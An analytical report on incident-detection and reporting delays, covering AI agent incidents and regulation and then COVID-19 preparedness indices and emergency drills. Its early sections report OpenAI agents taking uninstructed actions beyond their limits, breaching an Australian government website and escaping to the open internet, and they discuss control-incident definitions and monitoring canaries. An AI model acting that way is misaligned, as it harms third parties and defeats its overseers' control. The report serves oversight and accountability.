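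Even the strictest rule would cut the delay by less than a third. Every reporting deadline runs from when the developer finds out, so the first 54 days would not change. A developer could also start the clock later by taking longer to decide that something has happened, and might defend this by saying it was validating the facts, the explanation OpenAI gave.

The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside California's rule. The act covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control or a theft of model weights that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in Australia, and nobody has said that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU code's category of serious cyber breaches is a closer fit, although the Commission might not consider an unreleased model's visit to an Australian website to be within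 its remit. Reports under the three rules go to the California Office of Emergency Services, New York State and the EU's AI Office, and none of the rules would have obliged OpenAI to notify Services Australia.

Evaluators will have less data than they would like. A Californian report must give the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model. The state can work out the time from incident to report, but without the discovery date it cannot separate slow detection from slow reporting. California keeps individual reports out of public records and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The EU code calls for start and end dates, or the best available estimates, and for the chain of events, which is closer to what the African health ministries recorded for their outbreaks. The EU reports are also confidential,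 so outsiders will learn how quickly developers report incidents only if regulators choose to publish the delays.

OpenAI also set itself a timetable on 16 September, when it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour along with six incidents. It would publish cases within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a slower track, on which the company promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". The Medicare breach belonged on that track, so the framework set no fixed deadline for the kind of incident that outsiders most need to hear about.

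Australia has promised its own rule, under which companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue, CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported on 10 November. The third of the review recommendations Australia accepted asks the government only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

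A new law would also have to name someone to receive the reports. At a workshop on 14 May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defined incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body. OpenAI's email to a public inbox hardly meets that definition, but OpenAI had nowhere obviously better to send it. If the delay ends only when a body responsible for cyber incidents hears of the breach, it lasted 88 days, until ASD heard on 15 September.

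### The October practices and their definitions

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents. CAISI worked on the practices for NIST. The document's title uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order had directed federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov.

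The practices came out 87 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but that interval is a poor measure of the agencies' speed because the work was already under way. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the same May workshop, quoted the AI Action Plan's July 2025 call to bring AI into existing incident response. Three CAISI workshops in 2025 had also produced repeated requests for guidance on incident monitoring (NIST, 2026). The guidance came out about 15 months after the plan. The preparation probably brought it out sooner after the attack than a fresh start would have, though nobody has timed similar guidance that NIST wrote from scratch.

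The definitions set out in National Law Review may be more useful to an evaluator than the advice. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether those exist to limit the task or to keep humans in charge. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. "Uninstructed" excludes anything the operator or an attacker told the agent to do. The agent hijacking that CAISI measured in DeepSeek's models would therefore not count as a control incident, because an attacker's hidden instructions caused it.

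The definitions settle some arguments about when to start measuring delays. The Medicare breach is a control incident, and the failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare look like a near miss. The models' escape to the open internet in May was probably a control incident in its own right, so the Hugging Face sequence would have started on or before 26 May, regardless of what happened in July. But the word "significant" is open to interpretation, and a company that wanted to record a shorter delay could decide that the May escape didn't qualify.

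One event can also produce two records. Services Australia would log the Medicare breach as a cyber incident (an attack on a computer system) detected on 11 September. OpenAI would log it as a control incident (one in which the AI system does the damage) detected by 12 August. Anyone merging the two registers would have to match the entries first, or the breach would appear twice with different detection dates.

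Several of the practices would shorten particular intervals or make them easier to measure:

| Phase | Practice | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Run drills and build ways to stop agents quickly | Shortens action |
| Detect | Watch models and networks in real time, and plant "canaries" that reveal an agent outside its limits | Shortens detection |
| Respond | Keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter, and look for similar agents with the same problem | Gives a reliable start date and finds related incidents |
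| Recover | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it | Measures detection after a fix |
| Report | Tell affected parties, meet legal duties, then share incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA | Shortens notification |

OpenAI says its current monitors would have spotted the Medicare activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. The company could test this by running the June agent's recorded actions through those monitors and reporting how many minutes they took to raise an alarm. An auditor could then check the result.

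Reports of near misses could be especially valuable, since three incidents are too few to show a trend and near misses should be more common. But sharing them is voluntary, and the developers that share are likely to be those that already look hardest for them. Australia's fourth recommendation suggests protections for those who come forward, modelled on the country's existing limits on how agencies may use what they learn about a cyberattack.

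### Incidents that nobody has found

The first table is right-truncated because it can list only breaches that someone has found, so its delays are too short on average.

The size of the error can be worked out under a simple assumption. Suppose that a number of breaches all happened *τ* days ago, that they take *μ* days on average to find, and that the chance of finding each one is the same every day. The average delay among those found so far is

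*μ* − *τ* / (*e*^(*τ*/*μ*) − 1)

If the breaches happened 150 days ago and take 200 days to find on average, the known cases have an average delay of 66 days, and 47% of the breaches are still hidden. If they take 1,000 days to find on average, the known cases have an average delay of 73 days, and 86% are still hidden. The averages an evaluator would see differ by only a week, although breaches take five times as long to find in the second case. Under this assumption, the observed average can never exceed 75 days, half the time that has passed.

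In practice, the chance of discovery varies from day to day because one discovery leads to others. Hugging Face noticed an attack, which led OpenAI to search billions of old test runs and find the Australian cases. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's and may have had the same trigger. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the Medicare breach might still be unknown, and 2026 would look safer. Likewise, a developer that has never searched its old runs may have a clean record only because it hasn't looked.

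When a developer starts searching its past agent runs properly, its average detection time rises that year, because the search mostly finds old incidents that went unnoticed for a long time. A regulator that compared developers by that average would reward those that did not search. It would be fairer to group incidents by the month they happened, state how far back each developer has searched, and compare the share found within a fixed time, such as 30 days. That share is still too high while some incidents remain undetected, because they are missing from the total.

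## Did countries rated as prepared respond better to COVID-19?

Three agent incidents are too few to show whether existing capacity speeds up a response. COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, and many governments already had a score for epidemic readiness. Researchers have since compared those scores with deaths and response speed.

### How the two scores work

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index in October 2019 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers used published information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, then combined the answers into six category scores and an overall score out of 100. Five categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system and compliance with international norms. The sixth, risk environment,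 covers conditions outside a health ministry's control, such as political stability, inequality and infrastructure. The United States had the highest overall score, 83.5, and the average was 40.2.

According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, "exercising response plans" makes up 13.7% of the response category's score, and emergency planning makes up 15.7%. Published information can show that a government held an exercise, but seldom how long the participants took to reach a decision, so a country that rehearsed badly could score as well as one that rehearsed well.

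The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is a WHO assessment that governments volunteer for. Outside experts and the country's own officials assess it together in 19 technical areas, and researchers often average the results into a single score out of 100. WHO designed the JEE to help countries track their own progress, not to compare them with each other. Still, the JEE and the Global Health Security Index rank countries similarly. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

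### Early results that pointed the wrong way

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, studied 36 of the 37 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Using figures for 15 May 2020, they ranked each country on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. Countries the index rated as better prepared tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.41. The United States and Britain, first and second in the index, came 32nd and 35th. New Zealand, 35th in the index worldwide, came first.

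The data were poor. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, which is impossible, and Britain's was under 1%, probably because officials there rarely recorded recoveries. Wide testing improved a country's rank on one measure but worsened it on another, because it found more cases.

The results also depended on the period studied. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) followed the major EU countries and Britain for longer. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed to −0.55 by July 2021, although the scores had not changed. A study that stopped in May 2020 probably measured, in part, which countries the virus had reached first.

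### How correcting the deaths can reverse the result

Raw death counts make prepared countries' responses look worse than they were. Countries with good laboratories and death registers count more of their dead (*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*). Worldwide, true deaths were at least three times the reported number. Prepared countries also tend to be rich, with older populations, and COVID-19 killed old people far more often than young ones.

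Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both in 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, the number above what a normal period would bring, whatever cause the doctor recorded. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

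*R* = *D* / Σ (*uᵢ* × *pᵢ*)

Here *D* is the country's excess deaths, *pᵢ* is the number of its people in age group *i*, and *uᵢ* is the American COVID-19 death rate in that group. An *R* above 1 means the country did worse than its age structure would predict at American rates.

Suppose two countries each have ten million people. Country A scores 70 on the index, and 20% of its people are over 65. Country B scores 30, and 4% are over 65. In the reference country, COVID-19 killed 12 in every 1,000 people over 65 and 0.5 in every 1,000 younger people.

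| Step | Country A (score 70) | Country B (score 30) | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 19,000 | 5,000 | A, by far |
| Excess deaths | 21,000 | 15,000 | A, slightly |
| Deaths expected at reference rates | 28,000 | 9,600 | |
| Ratio *R* | 0.75 | 1.56 | B |

Counting unreported deaths narrows the gap between high- and low-scoring countries, and adjusting for age reverses it. Ledesma and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Before they adjusted for age, countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.11 that could easily be chance. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39. When they also adjusted for income per person, each additional five points on the index was associated with a 0.21 lower age-adjusted excess death ratio.

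Adjusting for age matters most when the countries differ widely. Madden (2026) found in *Covid-19 related excess mortality* that this adjustment barely changed the ranking of a selected group of countries, although it made a large difference for a few.

### Why the corrected result is still in dispute

The reversal depends on estimates of excess deaths, which for most of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia come from statistical models instead of death counts. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the US-based Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they substituted estimates from WHO or The Economist, the link with preparedness disappeared. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's figures were generally two to three times WHO's. In the invented example, halving country B's excess deaths would cut its ratio from 1.56 to 0.78, almost the same as country A's.

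Ledesma and colleagues defended their choice of IHME's estimates by arguing that the other two sets track reported deaths, which are least reliable where preparedness is low. A post-mortem study in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as officials had reported. But if IHME's model predicts more deaths wherever health systems are weak, any link between its estimates and preparedness scores would partly reflect that assumption.

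The age correction may also favour prepared countries. Some evidence suggests that death rates rise less steeply with age outside rich countries. If so, American rates predict too few deaths in a young, poor country, and its ratio is too high. The researchers got nearly identical ratios with 21 other reference countries, but all 21 were in Europe, North America or north-east Asia, so this check could not detect the problem.

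The statistics are weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. Because the researchers ran 57 tests, they set a strict cut-off for statistical significance, a p-value of 0.0009. After they adjusted for income, the overall index narrowly missed this cut-off, with a p-value of 0.0015. Of the six categories, only risk environment met it. Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

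Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also used IHME's estimates but found no link. They covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and studied infections per person separately from the share of infected people who died. After adjusting for factors such as income, altitude, population density and, for deaths, age and body weight, they found that neither the GHS Index nor the JEE predicted either outcome. The parts of the scores that cover detection and response didn't predict them either. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but low rates of infection and death. The study could still have missed a modest link with total deaths, because it split deaths into two outcomes and adjusted for so many other factors.

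Trust predicted infection rates better than preparedness ratings did. If the associations were causal, raising interpersonal trust everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. These estimates rest on correlations between countries, and most of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

A more recent study suggests that the scores partly reflect wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covered only 59 countries with complete monthly death records, so it relied less on modelled deaths. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced economies (average score 58) and emerging ones (average score 47) were analysed separately, the link weakened in both groups and was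 not statistically significant in most years. The best evidence for preparedness is that detection and risk environment predicted lower mortality in 2021, the only two of the six categories to do so in a model that included all six and the type of economy.

### What the individual items predicted

Funders need to know which capacities helped. Ledesma and colleagues reported how each item correlated with the age-adjusted death ratio, so a negative correlation means that countries scoring higher on that item tended to have lower death ratios.

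| Item in the GHS Index | Correlation with the death ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.40 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

The last three are the closest to the standing capacity a ministry would budget for, and none of their correlations was distinguishable from zero. Exercises and epidemiologists may still be useful, since an index that records only whether something exists is a crude measure, and crude measures produce weak correlations. Outside the risk environment category, only cross-border agreements on health emergencies passed the strict cut-off after the adjustment for income.

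The United States had the highest score of all, but its death ratio was only the 41st lowest of 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blamed the states' differing control strategies, mixed public messages and early rules that stopped existing laboratories from rolling out tests quickly.

### The first case each country found

Deaths are only an indirect measure of response time, so Haider and colleagues' direct test of speed is more relevant here. They counted the days from 31 December 2019, when WHO's office in China learned of the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, until each country confirmed its first case. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had confirmed a case, and the researchers treated the rest as censored.

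The 13 countries that the index rated most prepared for detection found their first case after a median of 26 days. The 11 in the middle band took 30, and the two rated least prepared took 27. The number of infected air passengers likely to arrive from China predicted the timing much better. Excluding Nepal, which found a case early despite its low risk, that number explained 63% of the variation, and the preparedness score added almost nothing.

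This is weak evidence that preparedness does not speed up detection, because detection time was measured from the wrong event. A country with many flights from Wuhan found a case early largely because infected travellers arrived early. Detection time should be measured from the first infected traveller's arrival, but nobody knows when most of those travellers landed. Officials who use the 7-1-7 outbreak target face the same difficulty when they date an outbreak's emergence. Treating countries with no confirmed case as censored doesn't solve the problem either, since such a country may have missed a case or had none to find.

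### Effective governments that restricted late

Restrictions are easier to date than infections. According to Leiden University, European governments closed schools, banned meetings and imposed lockdowns in spring 2020, some when they knew of few cases and others only after thousands of infections and hundreds of deaths. Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit of Leiden found in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences?* (2021) that governments rated as more effective did not act sooner, and sometimes acted later.

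A capable government may have been able to afford to wait. If it had more hospital beds, it could let more people fall ill before it had to close schools. But epidemics grow exponentially, so this advantage is smaller than it sounds. If the number of patients doubles every *d* days, a country with *K₂* beds can wait longer than one with *K₁* beds by

*d* × log₂(*K₂* / *K₁*)

If cases double every three days, having twice as many hospital beds delays the point when they fill up by three days. A two-week delay would take about 25 times as many beds. Testing and contact tracing can gain more time because they slow the growth in cases. If they lengthened the doubling time to six days, every remaining doubling would take twice as long. Waiting for weeks therefore made sense only for a government that could slow the virus, and a government that waited because its hospitals were good was probably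 overconfident.

Trust may also have made formal orders less urgent. Besley and Dann (2023), in *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key to government pandemic*, argue that a state's capacity includes its citizens' willingness to comply. If people stay at home when asked, a dataset of legal orders shows a late response even though behaviour had already changed. Evidence for this is mixed. Bollyky and colleagues found that people reduced their movements more in less corrupt countries, but reported no such link for trust.

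Effective governments are also often democracies, where more people have a say before the government acts. *Authoritarianism vs. democracy* (2020) found in simulations that decisions took longer when more people's preferences counted. To see whether the pandemic followed the same pattern, it compared how long 143 countries under four types of government took to go from their first confirmed case to a lockdown. This measure makes countries that detect the virus early look slower. If the virus reached two countries on the same day and both locked down on 16 March, but one confirmed its first case on 27 January and the other on 2 March, their recorded delays would be 49 and 14 days. The second country would look more than three times as fast because it detected the virus five weeks later.

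Political explanations may not account for much. In *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, Plümper and Neumayer concluded from earlier studies that theories about parties, electoral systems and trust had done very little to explain how European democracies responded.

Timing alone cannot separate these explanations, but other data could. If capable governments waited because they could cope, their hospitals should not have overflowed. If people had already changed their behaviour, phone records should show movement falling before the order. If governments were overconfident, deaths should be higher where they waited. The analysis by Ledesma and colleagues gives a partial answer. If preparedness had saved lives by leading governments to impose stricter rules, adjusting for strictness should have weakened the link between preparedness and deaths. The link grew slightly stronger,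 but this test covered how strict the rules were, not how quickly governments imposed them.

### Staff counts and false alarms in AI governance

An AI readiness index built like the GHS Index would count staff, budgets and agreements. The EU's AI Office would have scored about as well as UK AISI on staff, but only UK AISI could test Mythos in April. UK AISI would have scored highly on working arrangements with developers even in the week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it.

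Checking such an index against results would also be harder than it was for COVID-19. Few countries have an AI testing body, and most of those are rich, so wealth could explain any difference between their performance and that of other countries. Countries where AI developers work are also likely to encounter new models and incidents first, much as countries with many flights from China encountered the virus first. An evaluator could mistake the effects of this early exposure for a slow response or good detection.

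COVID-19 restrictions also had costs, which grew with every day that they came earlier. The same is true of restrictions on AI models, and the inequality for judging a testing body leaves this out. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm in a given period and *k* the daily cost of the restriction it leads to. If the testing body brings forward responses to real and false alarms equally, it pays for itself when

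(*p* × *h* − *f* × *k*) × (*T₀* − *T₁*) > *c*

If false alarms are ten times as likely as real dangers, and a day of needless restriction does more than a tenth as much harm as a day of real danger, responding faster does more harm than good. The US order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models came quickly, but its speed is not evidence that it was right.

A testing body can also make false alarms less likely. If it reduces the chance of one from *f₀* to *f₁*, and a mistaken restriction lasts *L* days, it saves

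(*f₀* − *f₁*) × *k* × *L*

even if it never speeds up a response. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 lagged behind the leading American models gave officials a reason not to overreact. If they then did nothing, anyone timing the government would have found no response to record.

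## Surge capacity, drills and decay in emergency management

Preparedness scores such as the GHS Index are based on a government's resources and written plans, not on observations of how it responds. American emergency managers have tried timing responses directly. They have phoned health departments posing as doctors with an urgent case, counted the minutes until a crisis team reported for duty, and told hospitals at an hour's notice to find beds elsewhere for their patients.

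### What hospitals mean by surge capacity

Surge capacity is the ability to expand quickly beyond normal working levels when an event requires it. Hospital planners usually divide it into staff, space and supplies. *Surge Capacity and Capability*, a history of the idea, describes three levels. The conventional level is a busy day on which staff do their usual jobs with a little extra help. At the contingency and crisis levels, care moves further from the standard patients can normally expect.

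Many planners add a fourth component, systems, which is the vaguest of the four. *A Multisite Investigation of Areas for Improvement in COVID-19 Surge Capacity Management* notes that researchers have used the word for laws, financing rules, agreements between governments and procedures for how staff work together. Nobody can count these the way they count beds, but they still affect response times. A hospital with spare beds and willing nurses will be slow to respond if nobody has the authority to spend the money needed to put them to use.

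*Mapping infectious disease hospital surge threats to lessons learnt in Singapore*, an interview study of hospital staff, separates capacity (enough beds, medicine and people) from capability (the specialised skill to deal with a particular disease). An AI testing body needs both. If five developers release models in one week, contractors who know its tests could do some of the work. Extra staff are less useful when a developer releases a model with a skill that nobody has tested before. One participant said that institutional memory helped staff to "respond more intuitively" to the next emergency, but this was an opinion, and the study did not measure response times.

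### Calls from doctors who did not exist

In 2003 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that local health departments accept urgent disease reports at any hour and have a trained professional respond within 30 minutes. In *Improving and Enhancing Telephone-based Disease Surveillance Systems in Local Health Departments*, Dausey, Chandra and colleagues (2007) at the RAND Corporation tested whether departments followed this recommendation, using a random sample of 74 departments balanced by region and population.

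HealthDay's *Health departments slow to respond to disease outbreaks* describes 596 test calls made between May and October 2006. A trained caller with a disposable phone claimed to be a doctor or nurse with an urgent case and timed how long it took to reach an "action officer", the professional responsible for dealing with it. The caller then explained that it was a test. About a third of the calls were made outside business hours.

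| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to reach an action officer | 8 minutes |
| Mean time to reach an action officer | 63 minutes |
| Calls that reached one within 30 minutes | 75% |
| Calls that never reached one | 51 of 596 |
| Departments that met the 30-minute limit on every call | 30% |
| Departments with at least one call that never reached one | Nearly 40% |

The mean is much longer than the median because a few callers waited a very long time. Both figures leave out the 51 calls that never reached anyone, which is the censoring problem again. Counting each of those calls as a one-day wait would raise the mean to about three hours but the median only a little.

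The departments judged their own speed poorly. Before the calls began, 30 of them predicted that they would always meet the 30-minute limit, but only nine did. Written procedures were also a poor guide. Only 71% of departments had call-takers who all agreed on whether a formal procedure for handling such reports existed.

Whether a person answered the phone mattered most. When a person did, the odds of reaching an action officer within 30 minutes were about five times as high, and the odds of reaching one at all were seven times as high. A dedicated 24-hour line, the sort of feature a preparedness checklist would count, made no detectable difference. Departments that pay for live operators may also be better run in other ways, so the operators may not account for the whole difference.

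The departments' actual performance was probably worse than measured. Health directors had to consent to the tests, so they knew that calls would come at some point, and 46 of the 120 eligible departments did not take part. The researchers stopped after five calls if a department had met the limit each time, and made ten calls to the others. A department that answers 90% of calls in time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing a five-call test, so some of the 30% that succeeded may have been lucky.

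The 30-minute limit was based on judgement, and Dausey and colleagues found no scientific evidence for it. Many departments already thought it unrealistic, but CDC later cut it to 15 minutes, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds live operators are key disease hotline success*. Only about one department in eight had responded to every call within 15 minutes.

The calls came one at a time, so they measured how well the system worked on an ordinary day or night. They did not test how a department would cope with 50 calls in an hour, which worried doctors might make in a real outbreak.

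### Sixty minutes to assemble six leaders

CDC's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement* (2013) also attached a timed test to the money CDC gives states and a few large cities for emergency preparedness. A funded agency has at most 60 minutes to fill six lead roles: an incident commander, a public information officer, and the heads of operations, planning, logistics and finance. The time runs from when an official begins calling these people in until the last of them reports for duty. Each year the agency must report at least one assembly, in a drill or a real incident, that staff did not know about in advance.

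By this measure, readiness improved. The share of agencies that met the limit rose from 89% in the 2012 financial year to 96% in 2013 and 2014 and 100% in 2015, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in *Goal 2. Objective 4*.

The result is much less impressive than it looks because the clock starts only when an official picks up the phone, after somebody has already noticed the event and decided that it needs a response. The clock would not have started during the day and a half that OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unread in Australia. The other rules are also generous. Staff may report online instead of in person, and in some places one person may fill several roles. Before a hurricane, managers may warn staff that a call could come in the next 24 hours and still record the assembly as unannounced.

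Agencies report their own times and may choose which of several assemblies to report, provided that it meets all the conditions. An agency that makes four attempts a year, with a 50% chance of success on each, has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of succeeding at least once. If it reports its best attempt, it will nearly always appear ready, although it would be late in half of real emergencies. CDC wanted the measure partly to improve agencies' performance, and reporting the best attempt does not interfere with that, but it does make comparisons between years less reliable.

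Better software explains some of the gain. New Jersey met its own target for activating staff in 2012 because it had improved its notification system, according to the New Jersey Department of Health's *Public Health Preparedness*. The software would also save time in a real emergency, but only in sending messages. An evaluator who credited the faster activation to training or extra staff would recommend the wrong purchase.

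### Evacuating hospitals without moving a patient

The Coalition Surge Test comes closest to testing surge capacity itself. It was a requirement for health care coalitions, regional groups of hospitals and other providers that receive federal preparedness money. The idea came from New York hospitals' experience during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, according to JSI, a consultancy that runs the exercises.

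*Coalition Surge Test*, from HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, describes a hospital evacuation drill for health care coalitions. Participants do not know the date or which hospitals will have to evacuate. The evacuating hospitals together hold at least a fifth of the coalition's acute-care beds. Assessors phone those hospitals 60 minutes before the official start and tell them to open their command centres. The assessors then arrive in person and announce that the building must be empty within about four hours. Staff count their patients, phone other hospitals to find a suitable bed for each one, and arrange transport, but they do not move any patients.

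An evaluator who timed the exercise from its official start would miss the first hour, so a hospital that took ten minutes to open its command centre would get the same result as one that took 55. This is why ASPR's manual calls the test "low/no-notice".

Coalitions seem to publish their results one at a time, if at all. NCTTRAC's *TSA-E Health Care Coalition Surge Test* reports that in March 2018 a coalition in north Texas found places for 139 patients from hospitals with 321 licensed beds in a simulated 90 minutes. Licensed beds are often empty, so the 139 may have been all of the hospitals' patients or fewer than half of them. JSI reported a four-facility test in which Cheshire Medical Center in New Hampshire evacuated close to 100 simulated patients. Neither result shows whether the coalition performed well, because there is no earlier test of the same coalition to compare it with.

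A long series of results might have supplied one, but the government replaced the test. From July 2021, coalitions had to run a different annual exercise, according to *Health Care Medical Response and Surge Exercise*. As with England's ambulances, evaluators cannot join the two sets of results into a single trend unless some coalitions ran both exercises.

### Whether a good drill predicts a good response

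To measure directly whether existing capacity shortens response times, researchers would have to drill many agencies, wait for real emergencies and then time the same agencies again. None of the three tests discussed here did so. Researchers designing a no-notice exercise for hospitals warned that existing exercises "may provide limited insight" into how much a hospital could really expand (*Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness*, 2017). *Evaluating Efficacy of a COVID-19 Alternative Care Site Preparedness Assessment Tool* points out that capacity for a catastrophe was largely untested anywhere before COVID-19. The GHS Index has an item on exercises, but it did not measure how well they went.

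CDC could get closer to an answer by comparing an agency's assembly times in drills with its times in real incidents. The records CDC already asks for distinguish the two, but the percentages HHS published combine them.

Until somebody makes that comparison, the best guide is how much of the real task a drill reproduces.

| Test | What people really do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's calls | Answer a doctor's call and find the right professional | The investigation that should follow |
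| CDC's staff assembly | Report for duty | Noticing the event, deciding to respond, and the work itself |
| Coalition Surge Test | Find beds and transport | Moving patients through traffic, darkness or floodwater |

RAND's test calls are the most realistic because the person who answered did not know it was a test until it was over. A staff assembly drill is less realistic because a real disaster may block employees' routes to work or damage their homes.

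The response to one real emergency depended on the skill that RAND tested. On 4 July 2025, a flash flood came down the Guadalupe River in central Texas. National Weather Service forecasters tried several times between 3.38 and 4.42 a.m. to phone the Kerr County emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office but could not get through, according to an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general described in Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* (2026). A single unannounced call at 4 a.m. some months earlier might have exposed this weakness, which a staff assembly drill during office hours would probably have missed.

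### How readiness fades

Even a realistic drill describes an organisation on one day. People then leave, phone numbers change and procedures go unused, which economists treat as the depreciation of a stock of knowledge. If *Kₜ* is the stock in month *t*, *λ* is the share that survives from one month to the next, and *qₜ* is what practice adds, then

*Kₜ* = *λ* × *Kₜ₋₁* + *qₜ*

The depreciation rate is 1 − *λ*. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this idea to American shipyards of the Second World War in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). Yards became more productive as they built more ships, but the knowledge faded quickly, so a yard's total output to date overstated the knowledge it retained.

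Suppose an emergency team loses 5% of its readiness each month without practice. After a year it has 54% (0.95¹²) of its original readiness. If it loses 25% a month, it has 3%. The rate of loss therefore matters far more than how good the team was when it finished training.

Because readiness decays, a drill's result depends on when it is held. If annual training restores a team to full readiness and the team then loses 5% of its readiness each month, it will be at 54% just before the next course. A drill in the week after training will record nearly 100%, but the team's average readiness for an emergency on a random day is about 75%. Announced drills also overstate readiness, because staff revise for them. Training every three months would keep readiness above 85%.

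Contact lists are a simple example of decay that anybody can check. CDC tells agencies to update theirs at least every six months. If 2% of the numbers on a list go out of date each month, about 11% are wrong after six months. The chance that all six leaders have a working number by then is about 48%, assuming that errors are independent and nobody has listed a second number. Since the CDC clock stops only when the last leader reports, one wrong number can lengthen the recorded time. Four of the five directors whom Dausey and colleagues interviewed about their departments' perfect scores said they regularly tested their systems and updated their call lists. RAND did not ask the slow departments these questions, so they may have had the same habits.

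Institutions lose attention as well as skill. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), a study of the drug industry, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argued that a serious error makes a company concentrate on safety until its attention drifts back to other goals and it forgets part of what it learned. An institution is probably near its best just after a crisis, so its response times from that period are a poor forecast for five years later.

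No estimate of this kind seems to exist for an AI testing body. The shipyard rate would be a bad substitute because shipyard workers repeated the same tasks for months, while a testing body faces something new with each important model. Its tests can also go out of date even if its staff forget nothing, as UK AISI's newest cyber range did.

### A signature rule and the Texas floods

This kind of fading is gradual, but an organisation can also lose part of its capacity in a day without losing any staff. On 11 June 2025 Kristi Noem, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, began requiring her personal approval for any spending above $100,000 in her department, which includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA coordinates federal help after disasters. The Texas flood came 23 days later and killed at least 135 people.

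A dozen current and former FEMA employees told the Washington Post anonymously that the rule had delayed search and rescue teams. MS NOW's *In the spotlight, Kristi Noem brings the administration's brutal inefficiencies into focus* noted that its reporters had not verified the account. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Disastrous Policy Ripped Apart in Scathing New Report* reported that Noem did not authorise the teams until more than 72 hours after the water began to rise. Thousands of callers to FEMA got no answer because nobody had renewed the contract for its call centre. Ken Pagurek, who led FEMA's urban search and rescue work, resigned in frustration.

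David Richardson, FEMA's acting head at the time, gave a different account in September 2026, when he published a book about the flood. He told ABC News that it was "not true" that FEMA had withheld essential support (*Former FEMA administrator speaks out about Kristi Noem's downfall, deadly Texas flooding*, 2026). He said that some FEMA teams were already on the ground and the Coast Guard was helping with the search, but also that he had overridden his department's headquarters to send support. If both claims are true, Texas got help sooner because an official broke the rule.

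Richardson's figures show why the approval rule could not work in a large disaster. He expected to have to write contracts worth at least $500 million a day. If the average contract were worth $1 million, the secretary would have to approve 500 a day, or about one every two minutes for 16 hours. If she managed 100, the queue would grow by 400 a day. The same rule might delay FEMA by only a few hours on quiet days, but it left FEMA with very little surge capacity in the systems sense, however many rescuers the agency employed.

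Richardson also described exercises in which FEMA had modelled a major hurricane. Managers can learn of such a bottleneck from an exercise, but they can time the delay only if the secretary's office takes part and participants actually have to wait for her signature. A drill that ended when FEMA staff had drafted the contract would have shown no change after 11 June.

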